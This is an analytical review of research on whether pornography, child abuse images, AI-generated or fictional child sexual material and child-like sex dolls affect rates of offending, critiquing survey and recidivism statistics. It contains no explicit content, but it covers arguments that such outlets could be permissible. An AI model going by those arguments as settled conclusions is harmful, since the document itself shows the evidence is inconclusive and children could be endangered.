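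Burnay, Kepes and Bushman (2022), in *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes*, found that exposure to sexualised media was associated with more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and attitudes towards women, especially when the media also contained violence. Their review covers a wider range of media than pornography, and many of its outcomes are beliefs or feelings, which are very different from assault.

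All three teams found the clearest association for violent material. Violent pornography is also the closest parallel to an outlet for a man with rape fantasies. But selection effects should also be strongest there, because men aroused by violence have more reason than others to seek it out.

### Men who are already at risk

A weak average effect could hide a strong one in a small group. Psychologist Neil Malamuth's *confluence model* predicts this. In the model, men are most likely to be sexually aggressive if they score high on both *hostile masculinity* and *impersonal sexuality*. Hostile masculinity is an insecure, distrustful hostility towards women, combined with satisfaction from dominating them. Impersonal sexuality is a preference for sex without commitment or intimacy. Pornography is a secondary factor, and matters mainly for men who already score high on both.

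Malamuth, Addison and Koss (2000), in *Pornography and sexual aggression*, found that frequent pornography use was associated with sexual aggression, particularly for violent pornography and for men at high risk of such aggression. They suggested that aggressive men interpret and react to the same material differently from other men. If the reaction matters more than the amount, this could help explain the contradictory studies cited by Ferguson and Hartley, in which sex offenders had seen pornography later in life than other men and used less of it.

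Saqib and Davidson describe the main tests. In the first, researchers sorted 2,927 men (average age 21) into groups at low, moderate and high risk. Among the men at high risk, heavy pornography use was associated with more sexual aggression. A second test, on 102 students in Los Angeles, gave a similar result, but it probably depended on very few men. If a third of the students were at high risk and a third of those were heavy users, that group had about 11 men.

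In these tests, each man answered one survey, and sorting men into three groups leaves large differences within each group. The heavy pornography users in the high-risk group may have been its most hostile members. In that case, hostility would explain both their viewing and their aggression, and pornography would not have added to the aggression.

A study that followed two groups of adolescent boys in Croatia found no support for pornography's role in the model. Hostile masculinity was linked to sexual aggression in both groups, but pornography use made no difference at any level of risk. The researchers suggested that culture might explain the contrast with North American results. Measurement might also explain it, because the boys answered only a single question about unwanted sexual acts in the previous six months, and their answers at different times correlated at only 0.01 to 0.30.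 Behaviour does change between surveys, but it is hard to detect any effect on such an unstable outcome.

In their own survey, Saqib and Davidson asked 412 North American men aged 17 to 25 why they watched pornography. Men who used it to manage their mood, for instance when bored, depressed or sexually frustrated, were more likely to report having been sexually aggressive, even after allowing for the two core traits. This use is close to what defenders of an outlet have in mind, but they would hope for the opposite result. The finding is a correlation, and very frustrated men might be more prone both to watch pornography for relief and to pressure women. Saqib and Davidson had also expected this motive to strengthen the link between the core traits and aggression, but it did not.

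### What men caught with abuse images had already done

Malamuth later extended his model to CSAM and offences against children, but most research on CSAM starts with men whom police have caught and examines what else they have done. Viewing CSAM adds to the harm done to the children in it, so it is not a victimless outlet. Still, its users are the largest group of people with a possible sexual interest in children whom researchers have followed.

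*Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) examined whether online offenders had already committed contact sexual offences. In 21 samples with 4,464 offenders, 12% had a contact offence on record at the time of their online offence. In the six samples with self-reports, 55% of 523 men admitted to one.

Much of that gap must be abuse that never reached the police. Some may come from differences between the samples, because the men who answered questions about their past were not the same men as those in the larger set of official records. Both figures are about the past, so they can't show that images led to abuse. In the Canadian police files that Babchishin and colleagues examined, more than three times as many men went from a contact offence to a CSAM offence as went the other way.

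The most alarming figure comes from a treatment programme at a federal prison in Butner, North Carolina. *The ‘Butner Study’ Redux* (Bourke and Hernandez, 2009) compared men whose known sexual offences at sentencing involved only CSAM with men who also had a documented history of abusing a child. Only 26% of the 155 men had such a history at sentencing, according to *RIT study is Butner Redux deja vu* by NARSOL, an American group that campaigns against sex offender registries. After treatment, 85% had admitted to abusing a child, ABA Journal's *Child-Porn Linked to Abuse* reported, whereas earlier studies had suggested 30–40%. The rise from 26% to 85% means that about 80% of the men with no known contact offence at sentencing later admitted to one.

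Several things could have raised the figure:

- **Disclosure:** The men spent a long time in treatment, and staff used polygraph tests. Both may have brought out real offences that an ordinary questionnaire would miss.
- **Pressure:** Critics argue that polygraphs are unreliable, and that prisoners may have invented offences so that staff would not accuse them of being in denial.
- **Selection:** All the men were in federal prison and had volunteered for treatment. Bourke and Hernandez themselves warned that volunteers might differ from men who refuse help.
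- **Dropouts:** The programme began with 201 men, and the study left out 46, mainly because they withdrew or staff expelled them.

Dropouts can't be the main explanation. Even if none of the 46 had ever abused a child, the figure for all 201 would still be about 66%. False confessions are harder to rule out, because nobody can check an admission that names no identifiable victim. According to Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders* (2011), Seto, Hanson and Babchishin's review set aside one study, almost certainly Butner, as a statistical outlier. Most online offenders in that study reported contact offences.

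The study became part of an argument about sentencing. *The Implications of Recidivism Research and Clinical Experience* (2012), testimony to the US Sentencing Commission, criticises what it calls the "Pornographic Attraction Theory", in which images intensify fantasies, weaken inhibitions and lead to repeated abuse. It adds that this theory, prominent in Hernandez's work, had probably influenced the federal sentencing guidelines. Bourke (2012) defended the study before the same commission and denied that its delayed publication meant it had needed fixing. But even if every confession at Butner was true, a total of past offences is poor support for the theory, because men who abuse children may simply be more likely than others to want pictures of it.

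### How many commit a new contact offence?

Researchers follow image users after arrest or conviction to see whether they go on to abuse children. Seto, Hanson and Babchishin did the first review of this research, and two larger ones followed in 2025: *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals who commit child sexual exploitation*, by Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, and *Recidivism rates among online child sexual exploitation material offenders*, by researchers in London.

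| Review | Studies or samples | Average follow-up | New contact offence on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seto, Hanson and Babchishin | 9 | About 3 years | 2.0% |
| Baskurt and colleagues (2025) | 20 | About 5 years | 1.5% |
| *Recidivism rates among online child sexual exploitation material offenders* | 21 | About 4 years | 0.7% |

The exact rate depends on how researchers combine the samples. Baskurt and colleagues got 1.5% by assuming that all samples share one underlying rate, and 2.2% when they allowed the rate to vary between samples, which it clearly does. These figures are low, and Public Safety Canada puts the risk of a contact offence at about the same level as for offenders with no sexual convictions.

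The average also combines two very different groups. Within about five years, 0.6% of men whose sexual offences involved only CSAM went on to commit a recorded contact offence, compared with 8.8% of men who already had both CSAM and contact offences. Baskurt and colleagues conclude that the results don't support the *gateway hypothesis*, the idea that committing a lesser offence makes a more serious one more likely.

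Official records miss many offences. In studies that asked the men themselves, 38% admitted to using CSAM again, about nine times the official rate. For contact offences, Baskurt and colleagues found only two such studies, with rates of 3.8% and 0% after about two and a half years, and judged them similar to the official rate. This evidence is thin. The 3.8% comes from a German treatment programme with 132 men, so it amounts to about five people, and the 0% comes from a German study with six men. The 3.8% is also more than twice the official rate in half the time, or nearly five times as many offenders a year.

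The earlier gap between records and confessions gives a similar multiplier of 4.6 (55% divided by 12%). If official records miss new contact offences to the same degree, the true five-year rate would be about 7% for all CSAM offenders and 3% for those with no contact offence on record. This crude adjustment may be too high, because police watch convicted men more closely than they did before the first arrest. Even at these adjusted rates, more than nine in ten would not commit a contact offence within five years.

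Low rates after arrest are good evidence that most image users don't soon move on to abusing children. They are weaker evidence that images have no effect on risk. Follow-up starts when police catch someone, so a man who had already moved from images to abuse starts the study in the group with both kinds of offence. After arrest, image users may be in prison, in treatment or under supervision, and they have lost their collections. To measure the effect of the images, a study would need to compare them with similar men who never used images. If those men had a five-year rate of 0.3%, a rate of 0.6% among image users would mean that images doubled the risk, but if their rate were 1.2%, it would mean that images halved it.

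### What separates the two groups

Viewing CSAM can't by itself explain why some men who view it also abuse a child and others don't. *Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences* (Baskurt, O'Donaghy and Babchishin, 2026) compared 238 men who had only viewed images with 94 who had also abused a child. All were under supervision in British Columbia between 2005 and 2013. The paper then combined its results with those of a 2015 meta-analysis. The figures below are differences between the two groups in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the men who had also abused a child scored higher.

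| Characteristic | Difference |
|---|---|
| Previous offences of any kind | 0.44 |
| Access to potential victims | 0.34 |
| Drug and alcohol use | 0.32 |
| Emotional identification with children | 0.28 |
| Lack of empathy | 0.26 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.11 (not significant) |

The 2015 meta-analysis also found that men with both kinds of offence had a stronger sexual interest in children, by 0.50. If you picked one man at random from each group, the man with both kinds of offence would have the stronger interest about 64% of the time. None of these differences is large enough to tell reliably which group a man belongs to. They fit Seto's model fairly well, because they include a stronger motive, weaker restraint and more opportunity.

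Some of the new results should be treated with caution. The difference in empathy was 0.90 in the British Columbia sample but only 0.08 in the earlier studies. Baskurt and colleagues attribute the larger difference partly to a broader measure of empathy. But correctional officers scored the men as part of their routine work, and an officer who knows that a man has abused a child may be more likely to rate him as callous. The study also measured each trait with a single item.

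The images the men viewed distinguish the groups less well. Baskurt, O'Donaghy and Babchishin cite a 2014 study in which 62% of men with both kinds of offence had viewed the most violent category of images, compared with 52% of men with only CSAM offences. One group had 38 men and the other had 74, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Most CSAM users never come to the attention of police, and they may differ from those who do. *Investigating the Disparities Among Child Sexual Abuse Material Users* (Lahtinen, Honkalampi and colleagues, 2025) analysed an anonymous survey of 2,384 people who had looked for CSAM on the dark web. Of these, 474 said they had faced charges for a sexual offence against a child, 620 said they had faced charges for one against an adult, and 1,290 reported neither. People with a history of violence, online grooming or physical contact with children were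 more likely to report such charges, as were those who had looked for images of the youngest children.

That association could mean that people who are more heavily involved are more likely to commit contact offences, or that police are better at catching them. The survey's respondents were looking for images of children, yet more of them reported charges for offences against adults than against children. Either the people who use this material are more varied than clinicians assume, or some respondents did not answer truthfully, which researchers cannot check in an anonymous survey.

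### From ordinary pornography to illegal images

In a different kind of escalation, viewers may become habituated to adult pornography and move on to CSAM, even if they had no prior interest in children. *Crossing the Line* tested part of this idea in a 2026 survey of 228 men from the general population, who reported how their arousal and viewing had changed across mainstream, extreme and illegal material.

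Viewing of mainstream pornography increased most on average, but in relative terms viewing grew disproportionately in niche and extreme categories, including violent pornography. Relative growth can mislead, because a man who goes from one violent video a year to four has quadrupled his viewing but still watches very little. Movement towards niche material was associated with some involvement with CSAM, but the niche category combined dissimilar material, such as sexual cartoons, non-human characters and, among mostly heterosexual men, gay pornography. The paper suggests that the common factor is a drive to cross boundaries. If so, these men differ from others before they see anything illegal, and the association is partly a selection effect.

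Only two of the 228 men in the study said they had searched for sexual content depicting children, which is the behaviour that matters most here, though about 6% had come across some. Ten per cent said they had watched pornography that was illegal where they lived, and another 21% weren't sure. The men also described years of viewing from memory in a single survey, so their answers can suggest the order in which they viewed different kinds of material but can't establish that one kind led to the next. Testing that would require surveying young men repeatedly, starting before any of them had seen illegal material, and it would take many thousands of participants because so few go on to look for CSAM.

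### Most abusers and most users

People in this debate often quote one of two statistics. One is that a large share of men who abuse children have used CSAM, and the other is that a small share of men who use CSAM go on to abuse a child. Both can be true because there are far more users than abusers.

Suppose a country has a million men. *Toward a new tool for risk-assessment* (Pellowski, Bergner-Köther and colleagues, 2026) cites anonymous survey data in which 1.7% of men admitted having viewed CSAM, which would be 17,000 men here. The other numbers in this example are invented. Over five years, 1,000 of the million men commit a contact offence against a child, and 400 of those offenders had viewed CSAM.

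| | Committed a contact offence | Did not | Total | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had viewed CSAM | 400 | 16,600 | 17,000 | 2.4% |
| Had not | 600 | 982,400 | 983,000 | 0.06% |

In this country, 40% of the men who abused a child had viewed CSAM, but just over 2% of the men who had viewed CSAM abused a child. Someone who meets only abusers, such as a detective or a prison therapist, will often find that they had viewed CSAM. A clinic treating a typical cross-section of viewers would rarely see one go on to abuse a child.

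The table also shows that viewers were almost 40 times as likely as other men to commit a contact offence, so viewing is a useful warning sign for police even though most viewers will not offend in person. But the table would look the same whether viewing raised the risk, lowered it or had no effect, because it doesn't show how many of the 17,000 would have offended if they had never seen such images. If viewing had no effect, 400 would still have abused a child. If it had raised each man's risk by half, about 270 would have done so without it, and if it had lowered each man's risk by a third, 600 would have.

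## Do people who keep to fictional material or sex dolls offend less?

Most research on abuse images covers people who had already used recordings of real children. The evidence most relevant to AI outlets comes from people who say they view only fictional material, users of AI-generated CSAM, and owners of child-like sex dolls. People who say they view only fictional material report far fewer offences against children than people who also view CSAM. Doll owners report about as many offences as men who are attracted to children but don't own a doll. However, none of these studies recorded what people were like before they started using these outlets, so any differences may have already existed.

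### Fiction alone, or fiction and abuse images

*Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same* (Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin, 2025) compared two groups of people on a dark web forum for adults with a sexual interest in children. According to *Preventing child sexual abuse material offending* (Babchishin, Quinten and colleagues, 2025), the researchers posted a survey link in the forum with its moderators' consent and received 4,454 responses, of which 3,143 passed checks for honesty, attention and consistency. The average age of the people who passed was 29, and about 90% were men.

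The comparison covers 1,196 people who had viewed only fictional material and 1,807 "mixed users", who had also viewed images of real children. Only 12 people had viewed real images and no fiction, too few to form a group.

| What people reported | Fictional only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual contact with a child in person | 0.5% (6) | 7.8% (141) |
| Sexual conversation with a real child | 0.8% (9) | 12.0% (216) |
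| Arrest, charge or conviction for a sexual offence | 0.8% (9) | 3.4% (61) |
| Pressuring someone into sex | 2.8% (33) | 5.3% (95) |
| Sexual conversation with a fictional child | 38.5% (460) | 39.0% (704) |

The odds of contact with a child (the number of people who reported it divided by the number who did not) were 141/1,666 among mixed users and 6/1,190 among fictional-only users, which gives an odds ratio of about 17. This estimate is imprecise because only six fictional-only users reported contact. Its margin of error runs from about 7 to 38, though even 7 would be a very large difference.

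The two groups also differed in ways that could lead a person both to CSAM and to abuse. Each extra unit on a scale of attitudes that excuse offending multiplied the odds of being a mixed user by 4.9. The odds rose 2.4 times per unit for contact with people who possessed CSAM and 2.2 times for how attractive the person found children. When Samithamby and colleagues adjusted each factor for the others, the figures fell to 2.9, 2.1 and 1.7. Multiplying the adjusted figures shows that someone one unit higher on all three had about ten times the odds of being a mixed user.

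Similar traits are linked to abuse. Across the whole forum sample, antisocial attitudes and a stronger attraction to children each predicted both CSAM use and contact offences. The odds ratio of 17 is not adjusted for any of these traits.

The gap is still too large for one such trait to explain easily. The survey asked people how willing they would be to have sexual contact with a child, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 24.5% of mixed users chose 5, against 5.0% of fictional-only users. If only people who chose 5 ever offended, and did so equally often in both groups, the mixed users' rate of contact would be about five times that of fictional-only users, but it was almost 16 times as high. The rest of the gap would have to come from other differences, such as social ties or access to children, from an effect of the CSAM itself, or from respondents lying.

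Lying could certainly contribute, because someone who hides his use of CSAM will probably hide a contact offence too, and would then count as a fictional-only user with no contact offence. But even if half of the fictional-only group were mixed users who denied both, the six who reported contact would make up only 1% of the remaining half, still far below 7.8%.

The bigger problem is that everyone in the comparison used fiction. In the survey, people who also used CSAM reported more abuse than people who did not, but this is little evidence of whether fiction makes anyone safer. To test that, researchers would need to compare people who use fiction with similar people who use neither fiction nor CSAM.

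The way the groups are defined also hides escalation. Suppose 1,000 people start with fiction, which leads 100 of them to CSAM, and 20 of those 100 then abuse a child. A survey taken afterwards would find no offences among the 900 fictional-only users and a 20% rate among the mixed users. Fiction would look safe because everyone it had led to CSAM would be counted in the mixed group. Some of the real fictional-only users may still move to that group. About 16% of them chose 4 or 5 when asked how willing they would be to watch pornography showing a real child.

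The role-play figures are the most relevant to chatbots. Sexual conversation with a fictional child, for example through role-play or with an AI-generated character, was equally common among people who avoided CSAM and among mixed users. It should have been more common among those who avoided CSAM if it replaced CSAM, and among mixed users if it led people to CSAM. This is mild evidence against a large effect in either direction, though two opposite effects could have cancelled out, or a prior difference between the groups could have hidden an effect.

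The survey is harder to apply to AI images because it grouped AI-generated material with drawn material. A drawing of an invented child and a photorealistic image made from a photograph of a real child could both count as fictional, and people who used only one kind might differ greatly from those who used only the other.

### When adjusting for attitudes hides an effect

Comparing people who use more fictional material with people who use less comes closer to answering this section's question. Lievesley and Harper (2026) did this with people attracted to children in *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*. Use of fictional material was fairly common among the 265 people in their first survey. Among the 733 people in the second, those who engaged more with fictional material about children said they were more willing to offend against a child.

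That correlation did not hold in an analysis that included several variables at once. People with higher sexual satisfaction were less willing to offend, and those with more permissive attitudes to sex between adults and children were more willing. The material could still affect willingness to offend by changing these attitudes, so the analysis doesn't show that it is harmless.

A *mediator* is a step in the middle of a causal chain. If fiction makes people's attitudes more permissive, and permissive attitudes make them more willing to offend, then attitudes are a mediator. Adjusting for them means comparing users and non-users with the same attitudes, which removes from the comparison the harm the study is meant to detect. The following numbers are invented.

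| Group | People | Willing to offend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with permissive attitudes | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Users without them | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Non-users with permissive attitudes | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Non-users without them | 800 | 40 | 5% |

Overall, 15% of users are willing to offend, against 10% of non-users. Among people with the same attitudes, users and non-users are equally willing, so the analysis that adjusts for attitudes shows no link between use and willingness to offend. That result is correct, and the material has done no harm, if people with permissive attitudes just like the material more. But if the material doubled the number of people with permissive attitudes, it made 50 more people willing to offend. The table is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the attitudes or the use came first.

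Adjusting for permissive attitudes can even make harmful material look protective. Someone who has such attitudes without ever using the material must have got them elsewhere, perhaps from friends who abuse children or from a general contempt for rules. Those influences may also make him more willing to offend than a user whose attitudes came from stories. Non-users would then look more dangerous than users with equally permissive attitudes.

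Adjusting for satisfaction can also hide a benefit, if fiction makes people more sexually satisfied and satisfaction makes them less willing to offend. An analysis that adjusts for both attitudes and satisfaction measures only the effects that work in other ways, such as conditioning. Lievesley and Harper's result is therefore some evidence that those other effects are small. It doesn't show whether fiction does harm through attitudes or good through satisfaction, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

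Reported willingness to offend is also much more common than reported offending. In the dark web survey, 21% of people who used only fictional material chose an answer above the lowest when asked how willing they were to have sexual contact with a child, but 0.5% reported having done so. A study that measures only willingness may be measuring attraction to children, or frankness about it, rather than the likelihood of offending.

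### People who use AI-generated material

The largest survey to ask about AI-generated CSAM is the *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026) by Protect Children, a Finnish organisation. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, commissioned it to fill what its *Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2026) calls a notable gap in research on perpetrators. People who searched for CSAM on a dark web search engine saw the anonymous survey and links to help instead of illegal results.

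The final sample had 20,592 adults, who answered in 24 languages between June 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 76% were men and 75% were under 35, according to Soloveva's slides on the findings, *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*. About 35% had viewed or created AI-generated CSAM. Roughly 30% had viewed it and roughly 10% had created it.

Much of this material drew on images of real children. Among people who viewed AI-generated CSAM, 77% had seen images made entirely by AI, but 64% had seen altered pictures of real children, and 64% had seen modified versions of existing CSAM. Three in five respondents could not tell AI-generated images from real ones. Many users therefore would not know whether they had viewed only synthetic images, which makes it hard to study people who keep to them.

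Some respondents called AI-generated CSAM a "gateway". One wrote, "Eventually the novelty wears off and you need to see the real thing." This is what habituation would feel like to someone experiencing it, and it deserves some weight as a description of how escalation could happen. But the responses can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because the survey reached only people who were searching for CSAM. It would have missed anyone who had found synthetic images sufficient and stopped searching.

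Unless exposure before 18 was heavily concentrated among the youngest respondents, a large share of the sample saw images of real children before AI-generated ones. By the age of 18, 59% had already seen CSAM, often by accident, and more than half of the sample were 25 or older, so they turned 18 before AI image generators were widely available. AI could still have made their interest stronger or more extreme, but a one-time survey cannot separate that from the effect of years of earlier use.

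Protect Children reports that half of the people who had viewed or created AI-generated CSAM were involved in commissioning or producing it for profit. That is about 3,600 people, or 17–18% of the sample, although only one in ten said they had created any. The difference may be people who had paid someone else to make images and counted that as "commissioning". But it would be surprising if so many people who typed a search term were part of a commercial trade.

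Careless or joking answers are another possible explanation, and they inflate estimates of rare behaviour most. If 2% of people truly do something and one respondent in ten ticks yes or no at random, the survey result will be 6.8%. Soloveva describes the sample as people who said they had answered honestly, but someone who was joking could have said that too. On the dark web forum, almost 30% of responses failed the researchers' checks. It is plausible that about a third of these searchers have come across AI-generated CSAM, but I would not base policy on the profit figure until another survey produces a similar one.

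### Doll owners who answer surveys

Studies of sex dolls avoid some of these problems of definition, because a man either owns a doll or doesn't. Harper and Lievesley advertised an anonymous survey on forums for doll owners and on two peer-support forums for people attracted to children. They compared 85 men who owned a child-like doll with 120 men who were attracted to children but owned no doll.

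Each man read five descriptions of child sexual abuse and rated how aroused he would be, how likely he would be to do the same and how much he would enjoy it, on scales from 1 to 7. Doll owners averaged 2.14 overall and non-owners 3.00, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. If you picked one man at random from each group, the non-owner would score higher about two-thirds of the time. On the likelihood ratings alone, owners averaged 1.42 and non-owners 2.05. Only 38 owners and 41 non-owners answered this part, and nobody has shown that scores on it predict offending.

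Far more of the men answered questions about what they had done since turning 18.

| Reported behaviour | Doll owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual contact with someone under 16 | 15 of 74 (20%) | 16 of 102 (16%) |
| Sex with someone who did not consent | 10 of 74 (14%) | 8 of 101 (8%) |
| Obtaining or viewing sexual images of children | 36 of 74 (49%) | 63 of 101 (62%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study was too small to establish that the groups are alike. For contact with someone under 16, the figures are compatible with owners' odds being anywhere from about a third lower to three times as high. The questions also covered a man's whole adult life, so an offence from ten years before he bought the doll counts the same as one from last month.

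Both groups reported contact far more often than the users of the dark web forum did, which is surprising because they were recruited partly through support forums. But they were older, and an 18-year-old with a 15-year-old partner would have counted as having had contact. Comparing rates across different surveys is therefore a poor way to judge which outlet is safer.

Recruitment could explain the doll owners' lower willingness. Men may join a doll forum for photography or company, whereas men on a support forum are there because of their attraction to children. Five owners said they were attracted only to adults, and 18% of owners were attracted only to children, compared with 28% of non-owners. Each man also decided for himself what counted as child-like. Owners may have been less aroused by the descriptions because they were less attracted to children in the first place.

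In the simple comparison, owners expected to enjoy abuse slightly less than non-owners did, but after adjustment in a regression with 20 predictors, they expected to enjoy it more. That model used at most 79 men and included arousal, intention and enjoyment as separate predictors, although they overlap heavily. One of its odds ratios exceeds 7,000, a sign that it has far too many variables for so few people. The higher expected enjoyment is more likely an artefact of the model than a real difference, though Nottingham Trent University's *Do child-like sex dolls increase or decrease the risk of harm?*, a summary of the study, presents it as part of a "nuanced psychological profile".

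Lievesley and colleagues later described the doll findings as supporting a possible cathartic effect. The university more accurately summarized them as supporting neither higher nor lower risk. When asked about other uses for their dolls, 17 owners named photography and art, and only one named preventing offending.

*Child-like sex dolls*, a review, describes another online survey in which users reported less masturbation and pornography use since they began using dolls. Those attracted to children reported a greater drop in compulsive sexual behaviour. If accurate, these reports would matter because a high sex drive is one of the motives in Seto's model. But sex with a doll is itself a form of masturbation, so some of the drop may only reflect users not counting it. The survey was also for current users, so it probably missed people who had given up their dolls or been arrested.

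### Doll owners who end up in court

The evidence from criminal cases is much more troubling. Richards, Miles and Elias (2025), in *Sexual offending with child-like sex dolls in Australia*, analysed 14 court cases. Most of the offenders were men with no previous convictions and a diagnosis of paedophilic disorder or other deviant sexual interests. Most also had CSAM, and some cases involved contact abuse or dolls combined with photographs of real children. Richards, Elias and Miles (2026) studied newspaper reports of 33 Australian cases and found that the offenders resembled CSAM offenders more than men who abuse children in person.

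Both studies describe people caught by the authorities, and neither has a comparison group. Richards and colleagues conclude that most of the men in the court cases were already involved in CSAM offences. A doll is therefore unlikely to have started their offending, but it might have moved some of them closer to abusing a child.

The worst cases are the most likely to reach court. After border officers find a doll, police may search the buyer's home and devices, and a prosecution is more likely if they find something else. In Britain, a detective quoted in Police Professional's *Child sex dolls should be treated as a ‘flashing beacon’* (2017) complained that some officers closed doll cases without checking a computer or even speaking to the buyer. Those buyers may or may not have had CSAM, but a study of court cases would not include them.

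Border seizures show how much the fourteen court cases leave out. The Australian Institute of Criminology reported 133 dolls detected at the border between July 2013 and June 2018. *Border seizures reveal hidden risks of child‑like sex dolls* (Lark, Wigley and Berry, 2026) reports another 220 in the three years from mid-2020. Fourteen is about 4% of those 353 seizures, and nobody knows how many dolls got through undetected.

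A few cases are extremely serious. Lark and colleagues describe a man in Perth who ordered two custom-made dolls. After officers intercepted them in 2024, police discovered that he had made extensive preparations to abduct and abuse a child, and a court sentenced him to seven years and five months in prison. Investigating the order may well have protected a child. But he might have ordered the dolls because he was already planning the abuse, so the case doesn't show that they led him to plan it.

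Surveys and court cases select people in opposite directions, and each can mislead even when everyone tells the truth. Suppose, with invented rates, that 600 of 1,000 doll owners have viewed CSAM:

- **In court:** Police charge 2% of the owners who have viewed CSAM (12 men) and 0.5% of the others (2 men). CSAM then features in 86% of the court cases.
- **In a survey:** 6% of the owners who have viewed CSAM take part (36 men), as do 9.5% of the others (38 men). The survey finds that 49% have viewed it.

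The true figure in this example is 60%, but a researcher couldn't learn that from either sample. Even knowing the true figure wouldn't show whether the dolls had any effect.

Each side sees the problem in the other's evidence. *Sexual rights, child rights, and the ethics of prevention* (2025), a commentary on the doll debate, objects that researchers recruit from forums whose members campaign for legal access to dolls, then present those members' political aims as neutral findings. The objection is reasonable because anyone who wants dolls to stay legal has a reason to appear harmless, a risk Harper and Lievesley acknowledge. But the commentary also claims that most buyers already possess CSAM, citing the 14 court cases. Those cases cover only buyers who ended up in court, so they can't support a claim about buyers in general.

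### How a hypothesis became a finding

Legislators acted before any of these studies existed. In *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls*, Brown and Shelling reviewed the evidence for the Australian Institute of Criminology in 2019 and found almost no research on how dolls affect their users. They argued by analogy that a doll might be a step between viewing images and abusing a child, because some people who view CSAM move on to more extreme images and people tend to prefer physical things to virtual ones. They call this escalation "currently unproven".

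It treats the two hypotheses unevenly. It correctly says that there is no evidence of a therapeutic benefit, but it also says that it is "reasonable to assume" that dolls could increase abuse by desensitising their users, although there was no direct evidence for that either. It also cites as evidence of escalation the finding that men who abuse children own more extreme images than other CSAM offenders. That finding compares two groups of men and does not show which offence came first.

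The Australian Federal Police later expressed even less uncertainty. In a press release on the first Queensland sentence under Australia's 2019 law, they said the institute's research "has found" that dolls may lead to an escalation from images to contact offences. The review had offered this as an untested possibility.

No study has shown that dolls increase abuse, so a ban on them rests on caution or on a moral judgement about the doll itself. Legislators may still reasonably ban dolls before their effects are clear, because the lack of evidence doesn't make them safe. Cuvalo and Wekerle, who approach the question through children's rights, find very little scientific support for the idea that dolls reduce harm, and the surveys don't contradict them.

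Harper and Lievesley suggest recruiting men when they buy a doll and questioning them regularly afterwards. This would show whether owners differed from other men at the start and whether their attitudes changed later, which would also help with the mediator problem. Selection could still bias the results, because men who choose to buy a doll might have changed differently from other men even without one. The study would also be impractical in Australia, where possessing a doll carries up to 15 years in prison and volunteers would be confessing to a crime.

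## Should clinicians ever allow or provide a fictional outlet?

A therapist whose patient is attracted to children has to give advice without any good studies of dolls or fiction. *Media Coverage of Pedophilia and Its Impact on Help-Seeking Persons with Pedophilia* (2022) finds little evidence that therapy can turn an attraction to children into an attraction to adults, so preventive treatment usually aims to help patients control their behaviour and feel less distress. If the attraction lasts, a patient may well ask what he can do about it in private, and whether stories, drawings or a doll would make him less likely to harm a child.

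### The argument from harm

Moen and Sterri (2018), in *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography*, argue that someone attracted to children may do nothing wrong by using a doll or an invented character as an outlet. They regard the attraction as a misfortune rather than a fault, because nobody chooses it. In their view, sex with a child is wrong because it exposes the child to a high risk of serious harm. Since a doll or an invented character can't be harmed, they argue that an objection to these outlets needs a different reason, and they consider two.

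One possible objection to simulating abuse is that it is disrespectful or shows bad character, as the philosopher John Danaher has argued about child sex robots. Moen and Sterri reply that this may be true of someone who does it for fun, but that a man who can't change his attraction and turns to a doll instead of a child is showing concern for children. The other possible objection is that simulation might trigger real abuse. Moen and Sterri think the evidence points the other way, and conclude that such material should be legal in some form, though not sold over the counter. People might, for example, get access by registering with a psychiatrist, but Moen and Sterri worry that even this could be too strict because many people would not dare to register.

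The moral part of this argument is stronger than the empirical part. Moen and Sterri base their claims about the effect on abuse partly on Diamond's comparisons of the Czech Republic and Japan, which can't separate the effect of child abuse material from that of other changes. They also cite an internet survey in which 84% of respondents called child erotica a useful substitute for sexual contact with boys, though they accept that people may misjudge their own behaviour. They write that they know of no study showing the opposite correlation, but their footnote to that sentence cites the Norwegian broadband study, which found that sex crime rose as internet use spread.

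Moen and Sterri's case also depends on the idea that abstinence may fail. They quote James Cantor, a psychologist who works with men who have offended against children. In his experience, men offend when they feel most desperate, and blocking harmless ways of masturbating makes them more desperate. Even if he is right, a man can masturbate to his own thoughts without any doll or image. To justify supplying dolls or images, Moen and Sterri would have to show that these prevent abuse that private fantasy does not.

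### The argument from tolerance

Opponents think the material changes the people who use it. In 2021 the Australian researcher Larissa Christensen and two colleagues argued that virtual abuse material does not prevent offending and "can instead act as a progressive addiction". The campaign group Culture Reframed quotes the passage in its summary *Psychological perspectives of virtual child sexual abuse material*. As Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the argument, users build up tolerance and look for more extreme or real material, while anonymity lowers their inhibitions and makes it easier to believe that no one is harmed. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that online communities can reinforce this belief, so that members no longer see a problem or look for help.

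This is a theory, built largely on research about people who use recordings of real abuse. Christensen's later work adds little direct evidence. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* (Christensen and Vickery, 2023) analysed 25 newspaper articles about criminal cases. Its examples of possible escalation are the opinions of a support centre's director and a prosecutor, and one offender's fear that the material might lead him to abuse a child. His fear deserves attention, but articles about criminal cases leave out people who used such material and never came to court.

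A fictional outlet could make people more or less likely to seek help, and for a clinic this effect may matter most. A man who finds fiction sufficient might never call a helpline, while another might come forward only because he expects the clinic to discuss his sexual needs without condemning him. Lievesley and colleagues cite research in which some people attracted to children said they wanted help with sexual frustration. A clinic could find out which effect is larger by comparing how many people enrol and stay when it tolerates fiction and when it doesn't.

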